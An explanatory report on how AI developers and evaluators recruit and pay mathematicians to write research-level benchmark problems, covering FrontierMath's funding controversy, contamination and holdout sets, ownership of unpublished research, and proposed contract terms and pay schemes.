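# Paying mathematicians to test frontier AI models with hard problems

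## Why developers pay mathematicians to test their models

Since 2024, companies that train large language models, and organisations that measure those models, have hired or invited research mathematicians to write problems that the models cannot solve and to judge the models' answers. Large language models learn from vast amounts of text and write text in reply to a question. A fixed set of problems for comparing them is called a benchmark. The mathematicians' work is part of a wider practice called expert stress-testing, in which specialists search for tasks that a model fails, and the mathematicians look for errors in its mathematics.

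### Who asks, and what they get

A model's developer, the company that trains it, sometimes hires mathematicians directly. In the job advertisement *Tutor*, xAI, which develops the Grok models, seeks a specialist to select or create hard competition problems "to boost performance". Other developers go through a data vendor, a company that hires experts to write problems or grade answers and sells the result. Mercor, a San Francisco vendor, advertises one job writing and verifying multiple-choice questions for benchmarks (*Applied Mathematics Benchmark Specialist*) and another solving advanced problems to generate training data (*Mathematician*).

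Evaluators collect problems and run the tests, usually on models from several developers. The main one in mathematics is Epoch AI, a research organisation whose FrontierMath benchmark OpenAI funded. University mathematicians have also set their own tests. Scientific American's *AI scores a ‘C–’ on its hardest math test yet* describes First Proof, a project led from Stanford, Berkeley, Texas and Harvard, as a response to AI companies that rate their products on advanced mathematics problems, whether or not mathematicians care about those problems. *Benchmarks in Leipzig* (Stump, Calvo Cortes and colleagues, 2026) reports that 49 mathematicians wrote 100 questions that spring, most of them during a three-day workshop at a Max Planck institute in Leipzig. These roles overlap, since Surge AI, a data vendor, ran many of the Leipzig tests.

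The mathematicians who write problems, called contributors, also supply answers or proofs. At Leipzig, each contributor entered a question with its answer and, after five models had tried it, wrote out a solution with references. Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues explain in *First Proof Second Batch* (2026) that contributors to that batch supplied a complete proof of at most eight pages. They also registered in advance a statement outlining the argument, what was new in it and how hard the problem had been. The page limit in First Proof's *Third Batch Benchmark* (2026) was 12. Other mathematicians only assess work, either by refereeing a model's proof or by checking someone else's question before it enters a test.

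Hard problems with known answers can help developers tell a stronger model from a weaker one. They are also useful for publicity. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the page that launched the model of that name in September 2026, gives the model's 98% score on the hardest part of FrontierMath in its second paragraph, before any information about who can use the model.

The remaining use is training. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a problem many times, a program marks each attempt, and training makes attempts like the successful ones more likely. The model learns nothing from a problem it always solves, because no attempt is better than the others, or from one it never solves, because there is no success to reward. Training therefore requires much the same kind of problem as testing, a new one near the limit of the model's ability with an answer that a program can check. *First Proof* (Abouzaid,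 Blumberg and colleagues, 2026), the report on the project's first batch, points out that FrontierMath's format suits this kind of training. Some jobs combine testing and training. People hired for Mercor's *Mathematics PhD Students, Post-Docs & Recent Grads* job write original problems and identify gaps in a model's ability as part of a project to train it. Once a model has trained on a problem, solving it is poor evidence of skill, so it matters who holds the problems.

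### Why ready-made tests ran out

GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, and MATH, a set of competition problems, are free for developers to use, but their scores stopped being informative once models could solve nearly all the problems. PC Gamer's *A new math benchmark just dropped* reports that leading models had little trouble with either set by the time Epoch AI launched FrontierMath in November 2024, but solved under 2% of the FrontierMath problems. In 2025, Olympiad problems also stopped giving informative scores, because models could solve nearly all of them.

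A test is saturated when scores are so close to the maximum that it no longer separates strong models. This has since happened to the expert problems too. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026) lists 43 problems in the hardest tier, two of them public. OpenAI's 98% is 97.6% before rounding, or 40 of the 41 private problems. A better model could therefore solve only one more, a difference that could easily be due to luck.

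Published problems are also prone to contamination, which means that a test problem or its solution gets into a model's training data. For example, there are 8⁶, or 262,144, ways to join eight labelled points into a tree, a network of seven lines with no closed loop, and the formula is in standard textbooks. A model that answers 262,144 may have calculated the number or reproduced it from its training data, and it gets the same mark either way. If the line between points 1 and 2 is forbidden, the answer drops to 196,608, because each tree uses 7 of the 28 possible lines and so, by symmetry, a quarter of the trees contain the forbidden line. A model that gets the first problem right and the second wrong is more likely to have reproduced the first answer than to have calculated it.

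Real cases are harder to judge. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) follows the mathematician Terence Tao in treating contamination as a matter of degree. At one end, the model reproduces a solution it has read. Towards the other, it recombines published techniques, which can be legitimate research. The solutions to one problem in First Proof's second batch fell between the two. Three AI systems solved it, all by carrying over the proof of a similar problem that the contributor had already published, and several of the solutions kept that paper's labels and phrasing without citing it.

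The best defence against a model simply copying a solution is to use a problem whose solution isn't public. For research-level mathematics, developers have to ask research mathematicians for such problems.

### How this differs from security red-teaming

Developers also pay experts to probe their models for harmful behaviour, such as helping with a weapon or producing a working attack on someone's computer. "Red-teaming" usually refers to this work. OpenAI's launch page for GPT-6 Astra covers both security and mathematics tests, but the company treats success in them differently. Expert assessors found that Astra, without its safeguards, could break into hardened web browsers through previously unknown flaws, and the public version refuses to write even demonstration attacks. OpenAI advertises Astra's high mathematics scores and does not restrict the model because of them.

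The rules for testers also differ. A security tester may use any trick that works, since a real attacker would, but Stump and colleagues ruled tricks out at Leipzig. They told contributors that a model should not fail merely because it mistook a variable called π for the number π, or because the solution relied on work that was not public.

### Final answers, proofs and open problems

The cost of a test depends largely on what counts as an answer. A final-answer problem, such as the tree-counting question, ends in a number or expression that a program can compare with the answer key, which is the answer the contributor supplied. The writer must make the answer unique and hard to guess, and several of the Leipzig questions had so few possible answers that a guess could easily succeed. Still, the contributors needed only about six weeks to write their 100 questions, and marking was cheap enough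 to repeat on a large scale. Surge AI put every question to three models 20 times each, for a total of 6,000 runs, where a run is one attempt by one model at one problem. But the program checks only the final answer, so a model can pass by reaching the right number through a wrong argument, and a great deal of mathematics doesn't end in a number.

The answer to a proof problem is the argument itself, such as a proof that *n* labelled points can be joined into exactly nⁿ⁻² different trees. Few such problems come from real research, have a short proof and have stayed off the internet. In their report on the first batch, Abouzaid and colleagues estimated that a typical mathematician might create and solve a few of these a year.

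Checking proofs is a further expense. The 6,000 Leipzig runs needed no referees, but First Proof recruited 30 paid experts to grade the 39 solutions that four AI systems produced for the second batch. The referees, three for each problem, met at Harvard for two days, and at least two reported on each solution. Lauren Williams, a Harvard mathematician on the First Proof team, told Scientific American that the job is "kind of a painful, thankless task".

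An open problem is one that nobody had solved when the test began. One example is the Hadwiger–Nelson problem, which is to find the smallest number of colours needed to paint the plane so that no two points exactly one unit apart share a colour. In August 2026 mathematicians knew only that the answer was 5, 6 or 7. The problem is part of Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), a benchmark of 68 open problems that the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős posed or studied. Although the problems already existed, somebody had to choose them and state them exactly. Thomas Bloom, who maintains a catalogue of Erdős's problems, picked the 68 from about 650 that were still unsolved.

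Epoch AI accepts only proofs in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step, so that it doesn't need referees. This creates more work for the model. *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) describes an 18-page proof by an OpenAI model that grew to 1.2 million lines in Lean, mainly because it relied on a deep theorem that Lean's standard library did not yet contain. GPT-6 Astra's single pass through the list cost roughly $20,000, at up to $300 a problem. Epoch AI's broader collection, Open Problems, avoids proofs by using questions whose solutions a program can verify directly.

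A test made of open problems may be so hard that every model scores zero, and it then ranks them no better than a test on which they all get full marks. Four of the first five models to attempt the Erdős set solved nothing.

### What FrontierMath consists of

The original FrontierMath benchmark is a set of final-answer problems in four tiers, though Epoch AI now also uses the name for its open problems. In Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4*, the first three tiers range from undergraduate problems to exploratory problems suited to an advanced graduate student, and Tier 4 is research-level mathematics. A typical problem takes a researcher in the right field several hours, and the hardest take days.

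The finished set had 350 problems, 300 in Tiers 1 to 3 and 50 in Tier 4. It was completed on 30 June 2025, according to systems-analysis.ru, an unofficial encyclopedia. A year later, Epoch AI removed 12 problems when it corrected errors in the set, leaving 295 in Tiers 1 to 3 and 43 in Tier 4. It has published 12 of the remaining problems as samples and keeps the other 326 private.

A model under test receives the problem and the type of object the answer should be, and it may write and run Python programs. It then submits a Python function called `answer`, which takes no input and returns the result. For the tree question, `def answer(): return 8**6` would do. The function may run for up to 30 seconds, so the answer can be an enormous integer or an algebraic expression that would be awkward to type out. A correct result earns one point and anything else earns none. The model is also instructed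 to explain its reasoning, but the explanation does not affect the score.

### From November 2024 to autumn 2026

- November 2024: Epoch AI launches FrontierMath.
- June 2025: Epoch AI completes Tier 4, some of whose problems come from a meeting of mathematicians in Berkeley.
- July 2025: OpenAI and Google DeepMind reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, as djbinder recounts in *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (2026).
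- October 2025: Models have solved 57% of FrontierMath's problems at least once, by the count in Epoch AI's *AI in math*.
- January 2026: Epoch AI releases a pilot of Open Problems, made up of questions that had defeated professional mathematicians.
- February 2026: First Proof publishes its first ten problems and, about a week later, the solutions.
- May 2026: Mathematicians meet in Leipzig to write their benchmark. A week later, OpenAI announces that an AI has disproved Erdős's unit distance conjecture.
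- 10 June 2026: First Proof reports that seven of the ten problems in its second batch received a passing solution from at least one system.
- 12 June 2026: Epoch AI issues its corrected FrontierMath.
- 1 September 2026: Epoch AI launches the Erdős benchmark, on which GPT-6 Astra solves two problems.
- 6 October 2026: OpenAI releases results on 372 open problems, 42% of them with a complete Lean proof, by the count of Leech, Fraser and Grietzer in *On mass-produced math* (2026).
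- 14 October 2026: First Proof (2026) announces that the best system in its third batch solved nine of ten problems.
- 20 November 2026: Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, posts a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he found with the company's Claude models. Pagel (2026), in *What does it mean anymore to be a human mathematician?*, gives the length of the Lean version as 17 million lines.

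The best models have left few questions unsolved in the final-answer sets. After more runs in late September, only one of the 100 Leipzig questions remained unsolved. A larger share of the Erdős problems remained open, though people and AI systems together had solved 17 of the 68 by 29 October. Results also vary widely between models. In First Proof's October test, the one system that used an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run, solved none of the ten problems.

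## Agreeing who owns the problems and who may see them

A mathematician who writes a problem for a test hands over its statement, its answer and usually a written solution. The people paying for the test can set different terms for each. A developer might see the tree-counting question but not its answer, 262,144, or see both and promise not to train on them. These terms affect how to interpret the model's later score.

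The parties need to agree on terms before anyone writes a problem, because mistakes are hard to fix later. Once a developer has copied an answer key, it is very difficult to show that the copy never influenced a model, and a contributor who would have refused to work for that developer cannot take the work back. The terms should cover who pays, who owns the text, who may see the statements and solutions, and what those people may do with them. They should also cover who may publish scores and what contributors will be told about the arrangement. The FrontierMath agreement settled most of this, but many contributors didn't know its terms, and the promise not to train on the material was only verbal.

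### What OpenAI bought from Epoch AI

Nat Friedman, a technology investor, paid for a pilot of FrontierMath. Epoch AI then approached several possible funders for the full benchmark and reached an agreement with OpenAI, which supplied money and technical expertise. Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*, a note from January 2025, sets out the terms. OpenAI commissioned and owns 300 problems. It receives every problem statement and the solutions to all but 50 of the problems. Epoch AI may test any developer's models on the problems and publish the results, but it needs OpenAI's written permission to show the questions or answers to anyone else.

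The right to publish is valuable because it lets Epoch AI report a bad score for an OpenAI model without asking its sponsor. But the agreement also let OpenAI run most of the test itself, as often as it liked, on models it had not released, which its competitors could not do.

Frequent private testing can help a developer get a higher score even if it never trains on the problems. Suppose a developer has ten versions of a model, each of which would solve 25% of such problems in the long run, and keeps whichever version scores best on 250 of them. If the versions succeed and fail independently, the best score will be about 29% on average. None of the versions has seen an answer, but the developer has used the answers to choose among them, and the best score is partly luck. A promise not to train on the problems does not clearly rule out choosing a version this way.

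### What Epoch AI told the contributors

Epoch AI launched FrontierMath in November 2024 without mentioning OpenAI's support. On 20 December, OpenAI announced its o3 model with a score of 25.2% on the benchmark, when no earlier model had passed 2%. That day Epoch AI added a sentence to its paper thanking OpenAI for its support. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3*, more than 60 mathematicians had written the problems, under non-disclosure agreements that covered only the problems. In January 2025, a contractor complained in an online post that the mathematicians had not known about OpenAI's role and that most of them had expected only Epoch AI to use their work.

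Tamay Besiroglu, Epoch AI's associate director, apologised. He first said that the contract with OpenAI had prevented Epoch AI from disclosing the funding earlier, as Meyer (2025) reports in *‘Manipulative and disgraceful’: OpenAI’s critics seize on math benchmarking scandal*. Epoch AI later clarified that it had needed OpenAI's permission to name it in public. It asked for permission before the November launch and received it shortly before the o3 announcement. But the agreement had never stopped Epoch AI from telling contributors that an AI company was paying. The contract therefore explains why the public didn't learn OpenAI's name in November, but not why many contributors had no idea that any AI company was involved. Epoch AI accepted that it should have told them more systematically.

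The two accounts also differ on the problems Epoch AI kept back. Besiroglu had described an "unseen-by-OpenAI" set that allowed independent checks. According to the clarification, Epoch AI was still finalising this set and OpenAI would receive the problem statements.

Besiroglu said OpenAI had verbally agreed not to use the material to train its models. The clarification covers ownership, access and publication but does not mention training. Nobody can look up what a verbal promise covers. It might forbid training on the 300 problems but allow a developer to train on close variants of them, or to use the scores to choose between versions of a model. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and frequent critic of OpenAI, told one of Meyer's colleagues at Fortune magazine that the company should disclose whether it had trained "directly or indirectly" on the problems. OpenAI had not answered Meyer's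 question about training when his article appeared on 21 January 2025. Nat McAleese, an OpenAI researcher, wrote on Twitter that the company had not used FrontierMath data to guide the development of o3 at all.

Even if that is right, the contributors had a separate grievance. A mathematician may be willing to help an independent organisation measure AI but unwilling to help OpenAI build it. Contributors could make that choice only if they knew who was paying.

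### What withholding 50 solutions protects against

A holdout set is a group of problems or solutions that an evaluator keeps from the developer to check the developer's scores. A model that has trained on the solutions to the other problems should do better on those problems than on the holdout set. For FrontierMath, this means comparing scores on 50 problems whose solutions OpenAI lacks with scores on 250 whose solutions it has.

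With so few problems, the comparison can detect only a large advantage. If a model would solve 25% of new problems of this kind, which is about o3's announced score, luck would typically move its result by about 6 percentage points on a set of 50 and by about 3 on a set of 250. The gap between the two results would have to exceed roughly 13 points to be good evidence of an unfair advantage. A model that had memorised most of the 250 answers would show a far larger gap, but an advantage of 4 points, like the one in the example of the ten versions, would probably go unnoticed.

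The comparison also requires the two sets to be equally hard. The surest way to do this is to finish all the problems before drawing the holdout set at random. Epoch AI was still completing its 50 holdout problems after OpenAI had received many of the others, so a difference in scores might have reflected a difference in difficulty.

Withholding the solutions blocks the most direct way to train on the 50 problems, since reinforcement learning needs an answer key. But the economist Paul Romer argues in *A Harsh Lesson About the World of Tech* that if Epoch AI can find mathematicians to solve these problems, OpenAI can pay others to do the same, or pay the original contributors to share their solutions. He therefore calls the holdout set an illusion.

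Cost would not have been much of an obstacle for a company of OpenAI's size, since solving all 50 problems would take 100 working days at two days of specialist work each. A developer could also do without mathematicians by running its best model on each statement many times and treating the most common answer as correct, or by commissioning training problems in the same narrow fields.

Romer shows that OpenAI could have defeated the holdout set, but he offers no evidence that it did. The set is more useful than he allows. Without it, a careless employee could have inflated the score by adding a folder of FrontierMath solutions to the training data, and nobody outside the company would have been able to tell. A company that wanted to avoid detection would now have to deliberately obtain 50 more solutions and keep everyone involved quiet.

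Epoch AI would also have found it hard to keep the problem statements secret, because an evaluator testing a model that runs on the developer's computers has to send the statements there. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* describes one way around this, which works only for models that developers let others download and run. For data security, Epoch AI ran a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek on the servers of another firm, Fireworks. The service failed so often that Epoch AI settled for a random sample of 100 problems, which made the score less precise.

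### Whether OpenAI had a reason to cheat

Elliot Glazer, Epoch AI's lead mathematician, thought OpenAI had reported o3's score accurately and had no incentive to lie about its own tests. He added that Epoch AI could not vouch for the score until it had tested the model on the holdout set.

Romer disagreed with that last point. Scientists avoid lying about results because getting caught would end their careers. But in a market where one company ends up with nearly all the customers, he argued, a lie only has to last until that company has an unbeatable lead, because customers then have no alternative. He also complained that the terms were unequal, since other developers could not see the statements in advance unless OpenAI agreed.

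His account of the incentive depends on a company expecting to win the whole market. Google and Anthropic still compete with OpenAI, so it hasn't won the market, but a company can act on a mistaken expectation. Romer's complaint about unequal access applies even if OpenAI never misused the problems, because OpenAI could privately measure its progress on them and its competitors could not.

Romer also predicted that OpenAI would never let Epoch AI independently assess o3. Epoch AI later published its own results, which differed from OpenAI's. However, its standard FrontierMath scores combine all the private problems, including about 240 whose solutions OpenAI holds. Publishing a separate score for the holdout set would answer Romer better.

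### The terms for Tier 4

OpenAI also commissioned the harder problems that became Tier 4. In its January 2025 clarification, Epoch AI reported this second commission but gave ownership terms only for the original 300 problems. It promised to tell future contributors about industry funding and data access before they take part.

Epoch AI states on its original Tier 4 page that OpenAI has exclusive access to "a subset" of FrontierMath, and refers readers to a separate conflict-of-interest statement for details. Epoch AI kept that wording when it issued the corrected version in June 2026. "Exclusive" means no other developer has the same access, but the wording covers all four tiers and doesn't include a number for Tier 4.

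The number of solutions OpenAI had would matter a great deal for a middling score. If a model solved 20 of 41 problems and its developer already had the solutions to 20, the score alone could not rule out that the model had memorised every one. The number matters much less for GPT-6 Astra, which missed only one of the 41. Astra must have solved all, or all but one, of the problems whose solutions OpenAI didn't have, so memorising the solutions OpenAI received cannot explain its score if Epoch AI kept a reasonable number to itself.

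Epoch AI's terms with xAI were simpler. In July 2025, xAI paid for an evaluation of its Grok 4 model and supplied computing credits. Epoch AI signed no non-disclosure agreement and kept the right to publish the results whatever they were. It published a Tier 4 score of 2%, noting that technical errors had affected eight of the 48 private problems then in the tier.

### Tests with other owners

The mathematicians behind First Proof avoided most of these difficulties by taking no money for their first batch of problems. Abouzaid and colleagues report that nobody funded designing or running the test. No author worked for or consulted with an AI company during the project, and the authors promised not to while they contributed to it. The Simons Institute, a research centre in Berkeley, hosted the meeting where they organised the project, and one author had a research grant from a Danish foundation.

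They also published the questions for everyone at once and kept the answers encrypted until they released them. Anyone could inspect the questions, and no developer saw the answers early. However, each question could be used only once. FrontierMath's private problems can test new models for years, but readers have to trust the people who hold them. Unpaid work is also hard to sustain when suitable questions are so scarce.

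The Leipzig benchmark, written mostly at a research institute, falls between these two. No developer commissioned its questions, but Surge AI needed the text of every question to run its tests. A contract with a data vendor should therefore bar the vendor from reselling the questions, reusing them or writing variants of them for its customers.

A vendor that builds its own benchmark has a different conflict of interest. It controls the problems, so it does not have to give any developer early access. But it also sells problems to the developers it scores, and low scores for all their models suggest that they need to buy more. The vendor can partly address this conflict by letting an outside organisation choose the problems and check the answers.

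Working mathematicians propose the questions in Epoch AI's Open Problems collection, according to Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath*. All of the questions were unsolved, so there is no answer key to leak. If a developer pays mathematicians to solve one in advance, it has paid for new mathematics, though it could still dishonestly credit its model.

### What happens to a contributor's unpublished research

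Research-level problems often come from the contributor's unpublished work. Most of First Proof's first ten questions were lemmas, intermediate results that its authors had taken from larger projects. A knowledgeable reader can infer from a lemma what its author is trying to prove and roughly how, so a contributor who shares one risks revealing the larger project as well.

The risk begins while the contributor is still writing, because contributors usually find out whether a problem is hard enough by trying it on a model. Abouzaid and colleagues tried about 20 questions on models from Google and OpenAI before choosing ten. They turned off the setting that let the companies use their chats for training, but Google still kept the data for 3 days and OpenAI for 30. As the mathematicians understood the terms of service, OpenAI could keep a chat for longer if it removed the link to the person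 who wrote it, and Google could keep a chat for up to three years if its human reviewers had read it.

Storing a chat is different from training on it, and neither gives a company's researchers permission to read it. Removing a mathematician's name from an unpublished proof does little to protect it, because the valuable part is the argument.

### The dispute over the Navier–Stokes proof

In September 2026, this risk became the subject of a public dispute. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move. The Clay Mathematics Institute offers a million dollars for settling whether the speed of a fluid that starts out flowing smoothly can grow without limit in a finite time. On 8 September, OpenAI published a proof that it can, at least when a smooth external force acts on the fluid, which is one of the versions of the problem that the institute accepts.

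Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic had been working on closely related problems and had proved a similar result for the Euler equations, which leave out viscosity, the internal friction of a fluid. They had used several AI models, including OpenAI's. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* reports that Buckmaster questioned whether OpenAI had rushed to pursue a direction it learned about from the pair's work, and whether private material in Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, could have played a part. He also alleged that an OpenAI researcher had pushed to leave Alpöge off a paper because Alpöge worked for a competitor.

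*On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) gives OpenAI's own account. OpenAI began training a new model on 28 August. On 1 September its staff heard rumours that somebody had solved two of the Millennium Prize problems, seven questions for which the Clay institute offers prizes, and decided to try the model on all the open ones. They gave different versions of the Navier–Stokes problem to different groups of agents (copies of the model working with tools). A group of nearly 100 agents first solved a version of the Euler problem without an external force. OpenAI then moved its resources to Navier–Stokes, and a group of about 10,000 agents had a proof on 5 September, about 88 hours after the start.

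OpenAI denied that its researchers or agents had seen any of Buckmaster and Alpöge's work before its release, and said that nobody had accessed specific user data to solve the problem. It acknowledged that the two had been first to solve the Euler problem with an external force. It had offered them a simultaneous release and did not intend to claim the prize. However, it could not rule out that "de-identified data derived from their usage" had helped to improve its models, though it thought this unlikely.

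The public evidence does not show that OpenAI used the pair's drafts. OpenAI points out that the proofs differ significantly and that the two Euler results are not the same theorem. Any similarity could also come from earlier work that both teams used. Quanta Magazine reports that both relied heavily on a strategy that Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa had already developed. Charles Fefferman, who wrote the Clay institute's official description of the problem, called those two the heroes of the story.

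Whatever happened to the drafts, a rumour was enough to start the effort, according to OpenAI's own account. Knowing that a problem has probably just become solvable is useful to anyone who can put thousands of agents to work on it. Protecting the text of a problem is therefore not enough, and a contract would also need to stop a developer's research staff from learning what a contributor is working on.

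Axios reports that OpenAI does not train on business customers' data by default, but people with personal ChatGPT accounts have to opt out. A contributor who tries out a problem on a personal account may therefore have weaker protection than the evaluator who later runs the official test.

Alfes, Nikolaus and Thom (2026), in *AI and Mathematical Research*, propose stricter rules. Companies could use researchers' unpublished material only to provide the service requested, unless the researchers gave informed consent to other uses. This limit would cover testing and a company's own research as well as training. They compare the danger to front-running in finance, where a broker who knows about a client's order trades ahead of it. They propose safeguards similar to those in finance, with barriers inside the company to keep such information from its research teams, and records that outsiders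 can audit.

### The Fields Medallists' statement and AGMAI

Three days after OpenAI released its proof, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, published a joint statement. *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (Tao, 2026) gives the full text. The signatories object to AI companies solving mathematical problems "as a benchmark". They see famous problems as landmarks, and say that solving them has been valuable because mathematicians then spend years analysing and teaching the new ideas. When companies rush to announce solutions, they leave no time to write them up properly or cite earlier work, which raises questions of attribution and plagiarism. By 22 September, nearly 8,000 mathematicians had endorsed the statement.

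Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind, disagreed. He replied in *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (Proofs and Prompts, 2026) that the idea of mathematical understanding has changed before. Proofs such as the classification of finite simple groups already ran to thousands of pages, more than any one person could fully absorb. He argued that it may take many mathematicians to interpret what an AI produces, but that the same is true of some human work. His reply addresses whether such proofs are worth having, but not who should get the credit for them, which is the part of the statement that most directly affects contributors.

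In response to the statement, OpenAI approached several mathematicians about an external advisory board. The mathematicians agreed with the company to form an independent group instead, the Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence (AGMAI). AGMAI's *Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence* lists nine members, who take no payment and have no power over any company's decisions. OpenAI welcomed the group on 21 September in its own *Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence*, and announced there that the new model had by then resolved more than 100 long-standing open problems.

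Martin Hairer, a member who had also helped to write First Proof's first batch, defended the group's independence in *Why I agreed to join AGMAI* (2026). He said that members had signed nothing limiting what they could say in public, apart from obvious confidentiality requirements. He conceded that companies could ignore the group's advice or use it for publicity, but argued that mathematicians who refused to advise could hardly complain afterwards about how the companies behaved.

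AGMAI begins its first recommendations, *Responsible Release of AI-Generated Mathematics* (2026), by asking companies to stop testing advanced problems on proprietary models that other scientists cannot use. For companies that continue, the group wants each result to come with the model's name, the prompts, the time taken and the estimated cost. It also wants them to document how they came to use AI on that particular problem and, when they release many results together, how many problems of similar difficulty their models failed to solve. Such records would have helped in the Navier–Stokes dispute, because much of the argument was about when OpenAI started and what its staff knew at the time.

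OpenAI released its results on hundreds of open problems on 6 October. The next day, the Association for Human Mathematics accused the company of ignoring the central premise of AGMAI's advice (AHM 2026). The accusation is fair as far as the testing goes, but AGMAI had also asked companies that already had significant results to release them responsibly and as soon as possible, so publishing the results did not in itself go against the advice. The association also urged mathematicians to stop working with OpenAI. Mathematicians can decide whether to follow such a call only if the evaluator has disclosed who is paying.

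### A checklist of contract terms

The cases above suggest the following terms for a contract between a funder, an evaluator and the contributors:

- The evaluator names the company that is paying, and tells every contributor before they start work. If the funder changes, contributors can withdraw any problem that they have not yet handed over.
- The contract states separately who owns the statement, the answer and the written solution. It also states when the contributor may publish the problem or use it in a paper.
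- A dated list records which organisations receive the statements and which receive the solutions, with the number of problems in each case. The evaluator publishes these numbers beside the scores.
- The developer promises in writing not to train on the problems. The promise states whether it also covers training on variants of them and using scores to choose between versions of a model.
- The evaluator draws the holdout set at random from the finished problems, keeps the solutions from every developer, and publishes a separate score for it.
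- The evaluator may test any model and publish any score without the funder's approval.
- Developers and vendors delete test questions and drafts by a fixed date. The rule includes copies from which they have removed the contributor's name.
- Nobody who sees a contributor's unpublished work through the test may use it in their own research or pass it to a developer's research staff. An outside auditor can check the access records.
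- If a model proves something new while working on a contributor's problem, the contract settles who may announce it, how long they must wait, and how they will credit the contributor and earlier authors.
- The conflict-of-interest rule covers employment, consulting fees and free computing credits, and specifies whether unpaid advice to a developer counts.

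## Recruiting and paying the mathematicians

The way an evaluator pays mathematicians affects the problems it gets. A fee for each accepted problem encourages contributors to write a lot of them, while a reward that depends on a model's failure encourages them to study that model's weaknesses. Evaluators and data vendors have mostly used five schemes:

| Scheme | Example | What contributors receive | What it mainly rewards |
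|---|---|---|---|
| Fee per accepted problem | Early FrontierMath | About $300 to $1,000 | Volume |
| Reward if a named model fails | FrontierMath Tier 4 | $7,500 | Difficulty for that model |
| Prize pool | Humanity's Last Exam | $5,000 or $500 for the best questions | Standing out, sometimes through obscurity |
| Hourly pay | Data vendors such as Mercor | About $85 an hour on average, across all professions | Time, including time spent checking |
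| Authorship only | Leipzig | No fee, but travel costs for outside participants | Care |

### What each scheme encourages

Epoch AI reportedly paid around $300 to $1,000 for each of the first FrontierMath problems. At those rates, the 300 problems would have cost $90,000 to $300,000. A flat fee is predictable, but it gives contributors no financial reason to make a problem harder than required or to recheck it. Someone who spends 20 hours on a $1,000 problem earns $50 an hour, while someone who spends five hours earns $200 an hour. The evaluator's reviewers therefore have to maintain quality by rejecting weak problems.

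Tier 4 contributors earned $7,500 for each problem that OpenAI's o4-mini could not solve, according to Scientific American's *At Secret Math Meeting, Researchers Struggle to Outsmart AI*. This is a failure filter, a rule that a problem counts, or earns money, only if named models fail it. If Epoch AI paid the full reward for all 50 Tier 4 problems, it spent $375,000 on them, more than the highest estimate for the 300 easier ones.

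A problem can defeat o4-mini because of some quirk of that model and still be easy for the next one. Another Epoch AI prize partly dealt with this. At the Berkeley weekend that completed Tier 4, judges chose the best problem for its originality, its depth and how long they expected it to remain unsolved by AI. Epoch AI also gave participants a travel stipend, and in return expected them to arrive with a problem based on a technique from their own research.

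The Center for AI Safety, a research organisation, and Scale AI, a data vendor, released Humanity's Last Exam in 2025. It has 2,500 questions, about two-fifths of them in mathematics. The two organisations offered $5,000 for each of the 50 best questions and $500 for each of the next 500, or $500,000 in total. Anyone whose question they accepted could also be a co-author of the paper. At least 1,950 of the questions therefore earned their writers no money. Human reviewers looked at a question only after several leading models had failed to answer it. Asking about an obscure fact from a narrow specialism is an easy way to make models fail, though such a question is unlikely to impress a judge.

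Data vendors often pay by the hour. Mercor said in October 2025 that its contractors earned about $85 an hour on average, though that figure covers lawyers, doctors and many others besides mathematicians. At that rate, a contributor who spends two more hours checking an answer earns another $170, whereas a flat fee would pay nothing extra. Hourly pay also rewards slow work, so the vendor needs a way to judge whether the time was well spent. If it counts how many problems a model fails to solve, contributors whose problems are too easy may get no more hours, much as the failure filter would have denied them payment.

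Stump and colleagues report that the Leipzig contributors were not paid for their questions. The Max Planck institute paid for running the models and for travel and lodging for participants from elsewhere. Contributors were named on the paper and could use the models through a private chat service, which 39 of the 49 did. They could also see one another's questions, answers and solutions, so anyone who wrote a careless question risked embarrassment in front of colleagues. Their discussions led to several corrections.

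The Leipzig organisers also accepted a question only if at least two of five models failed to solve it, but no money depended on the result. Many contributors kept revising their questions in response to the models' answers even after meeting this threshold.

### What a failure reward is worth per hour

Suppose a problem takes 20 hours to write and solve, and pays $7,500 only if the model fails. The expected hourly pay is the reward multiplied by the chance that the model fails, divided by the hours worked.

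| Chance that the model fails | Expected payment | Expected pay per hour | Reward needed to keep pay at $187.50 an hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | $3,750 | $187.50 | $7,500 |
| 25% | $1,875 | $93.75 | $15,000 |
| 10% | $750 | $37.50 | $37,500 |
| 1 in 41 | $183 | $9.15 | $153,750 |

The last row uses GPT-6 Astra's record on Tier 4, where it missed one of 41 private problems. This estimate is probably too pessimistic, because contributors wrote those problems to defeat o4-mini, and someone writing for Astra would target its weaknesses instead. Still, a reward that was generous in 2025 could be worth very little now.

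Writing problems for an uncertain payment earns less on average than an $85-an-hour vendor job if the chance of being paid for each problem is below about 23%. At a 10% chance, someone who writes five problems has a 59% chance of earning nothing for 100 hours of work. A professor with a salary may not mind this risk, but a doctoral student who needs the money might choose the hourly job even if it pays less on average.

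Contributors can reduce this risk by trying an idea on the model early. Suppose a question and a rough answer take four hours, and the full solution, which the contributor writes only if the model fails, takes the other 16. At a 10% chance of failure, each idea then takes 5.6 hours on average and the expected pay is about $134 an hour. Contributors therefore have reason to try many quick ideas and keep the ones the model gets wrong. But a rough answer may be wrong, in which case a correct answer from the model can be counted as a failure.

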